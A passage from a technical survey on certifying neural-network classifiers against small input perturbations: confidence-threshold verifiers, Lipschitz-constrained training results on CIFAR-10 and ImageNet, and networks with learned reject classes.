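Athavale and colleagues gave their doubled network to Marabou, a solver that handles piecewise linear functions exactly. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so they had to approximate it. The confidence of class i is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) applied to the difference between the score z_i and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. This logarithm lies between the highest other score and that score plus ln(n − 1), where n is the number of classes. They used these two bounds for the logarithm and replaced the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

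Apart from a small term for the segments, the approximation can misstate the confidence by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

This is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold, the solver has to prove the rule at a threshold lower by this amount. With ten classes, certifying even 99% would mean proving the rule at 49%, but the soundness theorem covers only approximate confidences above 50%. The method therefore suits networks with few classes, and the paper puts the limit at five.

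The tested networks had at most 50 neurons and classified rows of tables, such as loan applications. For German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, a binary search found a threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds. Three other networks were robust above 0.5, the lowest threshold tested.

VHAGaR, the verifier of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, handles larger networks and works on images. It looks for the most confident input that some allowed perturbation can push into another class. The margin at that input is the threshold, up to rounding. VHAGaR writes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables, here one per ReLU, must be 0 or 1. The optimiser keeps a lower bound on the margin, which rises with each counterexample it finds, and an upper bound, which can fall as it rules out parts of the search space. A user can stop it at any time and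 safely use the upper bound as the threshold for rejection.

Two additions make this practical. The first uses similarities between the two copies. If the perturbation blackens one corner of the image, every neuron that depends only on the rest of the image has the same value in both copies, so the program needs one variable for it instead of two. The second is an attack with no fixed target image. It starts from up to 10,000 inputs that the network classifies with varied confidence, and adjusts them all to find inputs that are classified with higher confidence but still have an adversarial example. The best one gives the optimiser a good lower bound at the start. In tests on two MNIST networks, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the mixed-integer program without these additions.

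The six test networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons. Each run covered one class and one target class and had a three-hour limit. The gap between the bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou on the same task. Many of Marabou's upper bounds exceeded the highest margin any input can reach, so they could not be used as thresholds.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

Athavale and colleagues wrote a different kind of verifier, TwoSafe, for both the asymmetric and the symmetric rule. It encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move a limited distance. A matrix layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive bends the shape, so TwoSafe encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope, with one more direction to account for the error.

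TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each of the two inputs and a third for the difference between the two copies' values. Subtracting one input's zonotope from the other's would give too loose a bound on this difference, because the errors in the two copies would be handled as if they were unrelated. In a small example from the paper, the two inputs are identical, but subtraction allows the values of a neuron to differ by up to 1, while the third zonotope stays at zero.

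The starting shapes must cover all pairs of nearby inputs and no others. For an input value between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both inputs together, while b and c can separate them by at most 0.1.

At the output, TwoSafe uses linear programming to check, for each pair of classes j and k, whether j could lead by ln(τ/(1 − τ)) at x while k leads by as much at x′. For the asymmetric rule, k only has to come first at x′. If this is impossible for every pair, the rule holds. If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe halves one of the directions and examines each half. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the core lemmas.

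Since this check uses margins, a successful proof covers more inputs than the confidence threshold accepts. At τ = 0.9 the required lead is 2.20. With five classes, an input whose top score leads each of the other four by 2.5 has a confidence of only 75%, but the proof still covers it. A deployer could therefore threshold the margin instead of the confidence and reject fewer inputs under the same guarantee.

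The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved within two hours, out of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99:

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School (bar exam results) | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LHC (particle types) | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| HAR (activity from phone sensors) | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
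| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The perturbations are small. HAR inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of the range. At this radius, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric rule for HAR at 0.6 and timed out at 0.7 and 0.8, so the true threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9. The ACAS Xu proofs took up to 6,914 seconds and cover only a small box of the input space, in which two of the five inputs vary by 0.05.

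Athavale and colleagues compared TwoSafe only with the 2024 Marabou method, which ran out of memory on HAR and reported false counterexamples on LHC. VHAGaR had already handled networks with more neurons, though it measures confidence differently and analyzes one pair of classes at a time.

Another recent verifier, SABRE, also tracks differences between two runs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use it to prove that an output changes by at most δ between nearby inputs. If this holds for every class score, an input whose top score leads by more than 2δ has the same class as all nearby inputs. When its bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem according to which run has the larger value at a chosen neuron. SABRE and the faster method it runs first solved 319 of 817 problems, on networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. For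 the image networks, however, the proofs cover only pairs of inputs within a box around one image, which extends at most 12 of 256 brightness levels in each direction.

### How many inputs clear the threshold

Coverage is the share of real inputs that score above the threshold, and anyone with the network and a test set can measure it. The threshold's value is a poor guide to coverage, because rescaling all the scores changes the threshold but not which inputs a two-class network rejects. The published evaluations mostly report something weaker, such as whether any input clears the threshold.

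Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the margin of the most confident image in each dataset. The table shows this margin and VHAGaR's bounds on the threshold as percentages of the highest margin that any input can reach, averaged over classes:

| Network | Neurons | Perturbation | Threshold | Most confident image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
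| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | black 5-by-5 corner | 15–18% | 43% |

For both MNIST networks tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, even the most confident image has a margin below the threshold on average, so a classifier with these thresholds would reject practically every real digit. At 0.05 some images can pass, but the table doesn't show how many. Across all the experiments, the upper bound on the threshold averaged 0.9 times the margin of the most confident image, or 0.69 times excluding the experiments with shifts and rotations.

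A complete rejection rule would need even higher thresholds, because each run of VHAGaR rules out a change to only one target class, and the table averages the thresholds over targets. To rule out every change, the rule must use the largest threshold for each class. For the digit 5 with a square blackened in the middle of the image, excluding a change to 4 took a margin of 2, but excluding a change to 0 took 13.

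The thresholds are high partly because they must hold for every possible input, including images that look like noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also searched 70,000 dataset images for the most confident one that a perturbation could flip. For the 550-neuron MNIST network at radius 0.1, that image had a margin of 18% on the table's scale. Images with margins between 18% and 30% fall below the proved threshold of 59%, although the search found none that a perturbation could flip. Restricting the proof to meaningful images would help, but they note that such images generally have no formal description.

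If no input exceeds the threshold, the guarantee is vacuous because the classifier rejects everything. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. They verified the asymmetric rule for networks built from two-input logic gates, which a solver for Boolean formulas can handle directly. The confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that are switched on. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, they divided each numeric feature into up to 20 steps. When each feature could change by four or five steps, the solver still returned a threshold, but no input reached it.

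Kresse and colleagues point out that the 2024 study did not make this check. Its German Credit result gives some reason for concern, because the threshold of 0.75 held at every distance tested, from 0.001 to 1. Larger changes would be expected to require a higher threshold, whereas a threshold that no input reaches would hold at every distance. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks can pass vacuously, but argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. On a hard task, though, low confidence can be appropriate. Their German Credit network is right 71% of the time, so if its confidence matched its accuracy, its average confidence would be 71%, which is below the threshold.

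TwoSafe includes a light check for inputs that reach the threshold, and it found some for every network except ACAS Xu. One such input does not rule out that a network satisfies the symmetric rule trivially. If only one class ever exceeds the threshold, no pair of inputs can break the rule, and the classifier returns either that class or ⊥. A stronger check would look for a confident input for each of at least two classes.

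### Estimates from random samples

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assess robustness on random meaningful inputs instead of every possible input. They generate these inputs with a probabilistic program. An expert designs the program's structure, and they fit its parameters to training examples. The robustness risk is the probability that an input generated this way has an adversarial example within a chosen radius.

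About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. But someone must also determine whether each input is robust, which is the original verification problem. Li and colleagues relax this part too, by counting an input as robust if a random change within the radius alters its class with probability at most t. They plot the share of robust inputs against t.

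Random changes can alter the class too rarely to observe directly. If the margin under these changes is normally distributed with a mean four standard deviations above zero, about 3 changes in 100,000 alter the class. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of an altered class from the mean and spread of the margin. They correct these estimates with a slower method that approaches the rare changes in stages, each time keeping the samples closest to altering the class.

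This method scales to larger networks because it only needs to run the network, but it measures robustness to random changes. A network that withstands random noise but not optimised changes, like the small digit network of Szegedy and colleagues, could score well at a small positive t and offer no protection against an attacker. Random inputs also give a poor estimate of the worst case. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimated their threshold from 70,000 random inputs, the result was on average 25.6 times lower than the lower bound VHAGaR had established with counterexamples. A deployer who used the sampled value as a rejection threshold would accept inputs whose classification an attacker can change.

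## Training experiments: coverage and error of Lipschitz-certified classifiers

Proofs about ordinary networks often require confidence thresholds that hardly any real image reaches. Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant works much better. In 2021 a GloRo Net correctly classified and certified 58% of CIFAR-10 test images, and by 2026 a much larger network reached 82%. Researchers have published far less about how many images these classifiers reject and how often they misclassify the rest. The most useful figures on both come from the experiments with relaxed guarantees.

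### GloRo Nets in 2021

Leino and colleagues trained GloRo Nets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They measured distances in the ℓ2 norm and used a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, for colour images. Within that radius, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a level each.

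"Globally-Robust Neural Networks" compares GloRo Nets with two other training methods that give deterministic guarantees. KW, by Wong and Kolter, bounds a network's outputs with linear programming, and BCP, by Lee and colleagues, uses local Lipschitz constants. The paper also includes randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic.

| Dataset and radius | GloRo clean accuracy | GloRo VRA | KW VRA | BCP VRA | Smoothing VRA |
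|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 84.7% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | out of memory | 20.1% | 16.9% |

GloRo Nets had the highest VRA of the three deterministic methods in every row and beat randomized smoothing in two of the four rows. An appendix lists two slightly higher deterministic results on CIFAR-10, 58.7% for BCOP and 59.1% for Cayley. Both methods build networks from orthogonal layers, an approach that later work developed much further.

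An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study had a clean accuracy of 85.7%, almost nine points higher than the GloRo Net's, but a VRA of zero. The GloRo Net classified 18.6% of the test images correctly but could not certify them. PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient, changed the predicted class of some of these images (7.8% of the test set). It failed on the rest (10.8% of the test set), so some of those rejections may have been unnecessary.

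The GloRo Net certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for BCP, 42 minutes for KW and more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. Training it took about an hour and a half (800 passes through the data at 6.9 seconds each), compared with 2.6 hours for BCP and 8.6 hours for KW, which ran on a different graphics card.

### How tight the Lipschitz bounds were

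For the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave an upper bound of 15.8 on the network's constant. Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope and found one of 11.0, so the true constant lies between the two. The same product for an ordinary network was about 12 million. The steepest slope they found was 83% of the upper bound on MNIST at radius 1.58 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet.

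They calculated that replacing the global bound of 15.8 with 11.0, the steepest slope found by search, would raise the VRA on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. A slope found by search is not a valid upper bound, so 64% is the most that a tighter global constant could achieve for that network. Local constants might certify more, because the steepest slope found within ε of a typical test image was only 3.7. The proof that global constants are enough constructs a function that is equally steep everywhere, and the trained networks were still far from that.

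Replacing ReLUs with MinMax units raised verified robust accuracy (VRA) by several points on each benchmark. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, which can shrink the difference between two inputs, whereas a MinMax unit only reorders its values.

### Layers that preserve length

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if some change to the input is stretched as much as possible by every layer. Orthogonal matrices meet this condition because they preserve the length of every vector, but it is difficult to keep them orthogonal while training changes their weights.

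Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute each orthogonal matrix W from a smaller matrix V that training can change freely:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both vectors have length 5. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately to each frequency of the image, where a convolution becomes an ordinary matrix multiplication.

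Two earlier designs approximate an orthogonal layer: SOC uses a truncated series, and LOT uses repeated Newton steps. Approximation errors can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1, and the repeated steps slow training. The reflection formula avoids both problems, although a single layer that uses it cannot represent every orthogonal matrix.

Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, combines these layers with the loss that puts less weight on images that already have a comfortable margin. To justify that loss, they proved that a network with limited capacity, such as any Lipschitz network, cannot make the margin large on all its training images.

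*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrix W orthogonal by changing the training step instead of using a formula for W. Gradient descent normally adds a small matrix to the weights, which would destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies the weights by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, so the result stays orthogonal. Large networks need small steps, for which I + A + A²/2 is usually close enough to exp(A). For larger steps, the program adds one or two more terms. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

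LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, leaves the rest in place, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

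To see which changes mattered, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time from a network with 256 million parameters. The full network had a VRA of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255:

| Change to LipNeXt | VRA |
|---|---|
| No shifts | 53.6% |
| Shift every channel | 67.4% |
| No information about pixel position | 72.1% |
| No return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 72.3% |
| MinMax instead of its own activation function | 72.7% |

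The network must shift some of its channels to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Each of the other refinements adds about a point or less. The design's main benefit is that it makes very large networks practical. It works with 16-bit numbers, and a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

### Certified accuracy at three radii

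Hu and colleagues report the following CIFAR-10 results, except for the GloRo row, whose parameter count is calculated here from the layer sizes. AOL is an earlier design with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | VRA at 36/255 | VRA at 72/255 | VRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 2.3 million | no | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
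| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt and BRONet have almost equal clean accuracy, but LipNeXt's lead in VRA grows from 0.6 points at the smallest radius to 3.4 at the largest. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and VRA at 36/255 by two points, but lowers VRA at the two larger radii. Among models trained without generated images, AOL still has the highest VRA at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than that of BRONet or the small LipNeXt.

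Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training set helps most at large radii. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, these images add 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points of VRA at the three radii. Without them, further enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered VRA, because the network fitted its certificates too closely to a small training set.

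The gains from more data are likely to shrink. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Ten more doublings would require about a thousand times as many images.

On harder datasets, the same networks certify far fewer images. On CIFAR-100, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.4% and a VRA of 44.1% at 36/255, falling to 22.2% at 108/255. Increasing the network to 512 million parameters and adding generated images raised VRA at 36/255 to 55.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 256-million-parameter version reached 45.5% clean accuracy and 35.0% VRA without generated images, compared with 35.5% and 22.4% for the 2021 GloRo Net.

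### ImageNet

Critics of Lipschitz certification have often cited its poor results on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the radius 36/255 and for the much larger radius 1, which randomized smoothing researchers often use. LiResNet is an earlier network from the same group.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | VRA at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | VRA at 1 |
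|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt more than doubles LiResNet's clean accuracy and raises VRA by eight points. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point of VRA, despite having about 23 times as many parameters. This LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so it might improve further with them.

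Hu and colleagues also varied the network's shape on 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. Doubling the width twice, from 1,024 to 4,096, raised VRA from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. With a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

### Coverage and error under standard and relaxed guarantees

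*Relaxing Local Robustness* reports rejection rates as well as VRA. The last column below shows selective accuracy, the share of answers that are right, derived by dividing VRA by coverage. The radius is 0.141 throughout.

| Dataset | Guarantee | VRA | Rejected | Clean accuracy | Selective accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Standard | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| EuroSAT | RT3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
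| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: also the two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | RT5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: groups of five classes | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% | 80.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% | 62.0% |
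| Tiny-ImageNet | RT5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% | 50.1% |

In the RT3 and RT5 rows, "right" means only that the certified set contains the true label, and clean accuracy is top-3 or top-5 accuracy. The standard Tiny-ImageNet figures come from the 2021 GloRo Net, although the original paper gives its clean accuracy as 35.5%, not 34.6%.

Under the standard guarantee, the certificate works quite well as a filter for mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the network is right on about 47% of all images but 78% of those it certifies. It rejects 85% of its wrong predictions and 41% of its right ones, compared with 66% and 13% on EuroSAT, and 79% and 35% on Tiny-ImageNet. The network's mistakes tend to have small margins, so a test that requires a large margin removes many of them. However, the test greatly reduces coverage on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the standard networks certify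 only about 36% of the images.

The relaxed guarantee affects the three datasets differently. Counting certified wrong answers as a share of all test images makes this clear:

| Dataset | Coverage, standard | Coverage, relaxed top-K | Certified wrong, standard | Certified wrong, relaxed top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 79.6% | 92.7% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.0% | 43.8% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
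| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.1% | 55.3% | 13.7% | 27.6% |

On EuroSAT, the relaxed network answers more images and gives fewer wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, its coverage rises by eight points with about the same number of errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, coverage rises by 19 points, but 14 of those points are wrong answers, and half of the certified sets do not contain the true label. VRA improves by five points on Tiny-ImageNet, but this figure does not show the increase in wrong answers.

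The relaxation may not be the only cause of the extra errors on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and Fredrikson trained the relaxed network for 200 passes through the data and the standard GloRo Net for 800, with different learning rates. On the other two datasets, they trained the standard and RTK networks for the same number of passes.

### Which images the relaxed networks recover

The standard EuroSAT network rejected 39% of the images labeled "highway", nearly twice its average rate of 20%. The RT3 network certified 72% of these rejected images. It typically returned "highway" together with a class such as "annual crop" for a road through a field, or with "residential buildings" for a road near houses.

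Affinity sets recover part of this gain under a stricter guarantee. Allowing every class to share a set with "highway" and "river" raised VRA by five points, and allowing the two crop classes to appear together added another two. The total is a little under half of the improvement RT3 achieved without restricting which classes could appear together.

For 78% of the CIFAR-100 images that the RT5 network certified, the certified set of classes fell within one of the dataset's groups of five related classes, although nothing in training encouraged this. Rejecting the other 22% would raise the network's rejection rate from 56% to about 66%. A network trained with the groups as affinity sets rejected only 60%, so restricting the sets to these groups during training works better than doing so afterwards.

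Some evidence suggests that the relaxed objective also helps with the standard guarantee. The RT5 network certified a single top label for 5% of the CIFAR-100 images that the standard network had rejected. That is about 3% of the whole test set. Leino and Fredrikson do not report how often the reverse happened, so this may not be a net gain.

### Collision avoidance

Leino and Fredrikson had no access to the original data for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, so they generated random inputs and labelled them with the outputs of a public network for the task. They trained an affinity GloRo Net with three layers of 1,000 neurons, using pairs of neighbouring advisories as the affinity sets.

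At a radius of 0.01, the network rejected 19.5% of inputs and had a VRA of 74.9% and a clean accuracy of 85.8%. These figures imply a selective accuracy of 93%, so about 7% of its certified answers were counted as wrong because they differed from the public network's. Neither network's answer is necessarily the safe manoeuvre. The experiment did not include a standard GloRo Net for comparison, so it does not show how much the affinity sets helped.

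The GloRo Net is much faster than the formal methods that Gopinath and colleagues had earlier used to check the same kind of property. Their successful checks took 7.6 hours per input on average, and another 16% of inputs reached a 12-hour limit. The GloRo Net certifies a whole batch in milliseconds. However, Gopinath and colleagues were looking for the smallest radius at which the property fails, which is harder than testing one fixed radius.

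### How training moves a network along the trade-off

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (*LiST*, 2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with several limits L on its Lipschitz constant. The last column is calculated by dividing VRA by clean accuracy.

| L | Clean accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Right answers that are certified (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 89% |
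| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 79% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 55% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 36% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 1% |

Raising L has a similar effect to raising the factor by which Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores inside the loss, which favours accuracy over wide margins. A certificate at ε = 36/255 needs a margin of √2·L·ε, which is 0.2 for L = 1 and about 26 for L = 128. Once the correct class leads every other class by 10, its softmax probability is above 99.9% and the loss is almost zero, so training does little to widen the margin to 26. With L = 1, however, the network is too restricted to classify many of the images correctly.

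Almost none of the answers from the network with L = 128 can be certified, yet about a third stay correct under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a radius 3.5 times larger than the one used for certification. With a reject option, the network would abstain on at least 88% of images, though its answers on many of them are probably robust.

Raising the training radius has a similar effect to lowering L. Many of these losses set the radius by subtracting an offset from the correct class's score, which is equivalent to adding √2·L·ε to every other score, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did. With no offset, a version of the network that sets its own L reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% VRA. An offset of 3 lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised VRA to 63.1%.

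That version adjusts L after every pass through the data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. Without an offset, L settled at about 35. Matching confidence to accuracy helps users who reject inputs below a confidence threshold, but it does not produce the most certificates, since L = 4 gave a VRA 28 points higher.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained with radii up to 1.5 times the one they wanted to certify. Their two-billion-parameter network lost 16 points of accuracy on unattacked images when they raised the target radius from 36/255 to 1. A deployer must therefore choose the radius before training and accept lower accuracy on these images for a larger radius.

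### What VRA leaves out

The results for LipNeXt, BRONet and LiST consist of clean accuracy and VRA, without rejection rates. These two numbers only limit the coverage to a range. If a is the clean accuracy and v the VRA, the certified wrong answers make up between 0 and 1 − a of the test set, so

v ≤ coverage ≤ v + (1 − a), and selective accuracy ≥ v / (v + 1 − a).

The bounds are informative for the best CIFAR-10 network, with a = 92.7% and v = 81.7%. Its coverage lies between 82% and 89%, and its selective accuracy is at least 92%. For the two-billion-parameter ImageNet network, coverage at 36/255 could be between 41% and 84%, and selective accuracy could be as low as 49%. The 2021 GloRo Net has a selective accuracy of at least 72% on CIFAR-10.

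The number of certified mistakes, which remains unknown, can depend on the choice of loss. The offset loss rewards a wider lead only for the correct class. In the GloRo loss, the term for certifiability does not depend on the label, so when the network's prediction is wrong, it still rewards a wider lead for the wrong class. Giving this term more weight could therefore raise both VRA and the number of certified mistakes, and a developer who tuned the weight for VRA alone would not notice the additional mistakes.

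## Experiments: an added reject class, and detectors for existing classifiers

A GloRo Net calculates its ⊥ score from a Lipschitz bound, but a network can also learn when to reject if ⊥ is an extra class with its own weights. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained a classifier and its rejection region together. Their classifier was more accurate and more robust than an adversarially trained one that rejected every input within a fixed distance of its decision boundary. However, they measured robustness with attacks, and a better attack might have succeeded more often. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, used proofs instead of attacks to measure robustness.

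### A certificate with two acceptable outputs

Let x be a test image with correct class y, and let a be the added class. Sheikholeslami and colleagues want every input x′ in the ε-ball around x to get either y or a. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write this as a condition on each wrong class k:

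min over x′ of max( f_y(x′) − f_k(x′), f_a(x′) − f_k(x′) ) ≥ 0.

At each x′, at least one of the two acceptable classes must score as high as k. Which class does so can vary from point to point, for example y close to x and a near the edge of the ball.

To bound the minimum, Sheikholeslami and colleagues use interval bound propagation (IBP), a fast but loose form of bound propagation. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel of x′ lies within ε of its value in x, and IBP passes the resulting intervals through the network. If a layer's input intervals have centres μ and half-widths r, its output intervals before the ReLU have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constant terms. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. For example, if a neuron has weights 1 and −2 and no constant term, and its inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from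 0.1 to 0.3, its output interval has centre 0.1 and half-width 0.3. This interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 before the ReLU and from 0 to 0.4 after it.

The last layer needs a further step, because the condition contains a maximum. Suppose the layer before it has one neuron, with a value h between 0 and 2, and

f_y − f_k = 1 − h, f_a − f_k = h − 0.5.

Neither difference is positive over the whole interval, but their average is 0.25 for every h. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so class k never wins. In general, the verifier looks for fixed weights that keep the weighted average of the two differences nonnegative throughout the intervals. For given weights, the minimum is easy to find because each neuron is at one end of its interval. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best weights give the exact minimum of the larger difference over the intervals, so any looseness comes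 from the intervals.

The training loss has three terms:

loss = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_clean.

L_robust is the largest cross-entropy for class y over all x′ in the ball. L_abstain takes the smaller of the cross-entropies for y and a at each x′, and then the largest of these values over the ball. L_clean is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, and this term discourages the network from rejecting everything.

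Training uses IBP to compute upper bounds on the first two terms, and minimises those bounds. For L_abstain, let J_k be the most by which the score of class k can exceed the best weighted average of the scores of y and a. The bound for one image is then ln(1 + Σ e^(J_k)), summed over the wrong classes. With a single wrong class and the numbers above, J_k is −0.25 and the bound is 0.58. The sum has no term for a, so L_abstain does not penalise the network for rejecting a perturbed image.

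### Several reject classes

The score of a single added class is a linear function of the last hidden layer, which limits the region the class can cover. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with genuine inputs clustered around 0 on a line and attacked inputs clustered around −10 and 10. If two thirds of the inputs are attacks, a linear detector with one reject class errs on about 34% of inputs, because it can cut off only one side. A second reject class can cover the other side, which reduces the calculated error to about 0.5%.

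A single reject class and an extra layer that takes the maximum of several scores could achieve the same effect, but IBP's intervals grow looser with every layer. In a test on 400 points, IBP verified 14 through one of two reject classes and failed on 13. On an equivalent network with the extra layer, it verified 8 through the reject class and failed on 21.

However, adding reject classes can make results worse. Baharlouei and colleagues found that several reject classes often come to cover the same attacks while others go unused, which they call model degeneracy. In the example on the line, training can get stuck with both reject classes on the same side. With small CIFAR-10 networks, results improved as the number of reject classes rose from one to four, then declined, and ten classes did worse than one.

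Their remedy uses the weights from the verification step. These show how much each acceptable class contributes to the proofs. Let η̄_m be the average weight of class m over a batch of images and over all wrong classes, and let M be the number of reject classes. The loss gains a penalty

μ · Σ max(0, γ/(M + 1) − η̄_m)²,

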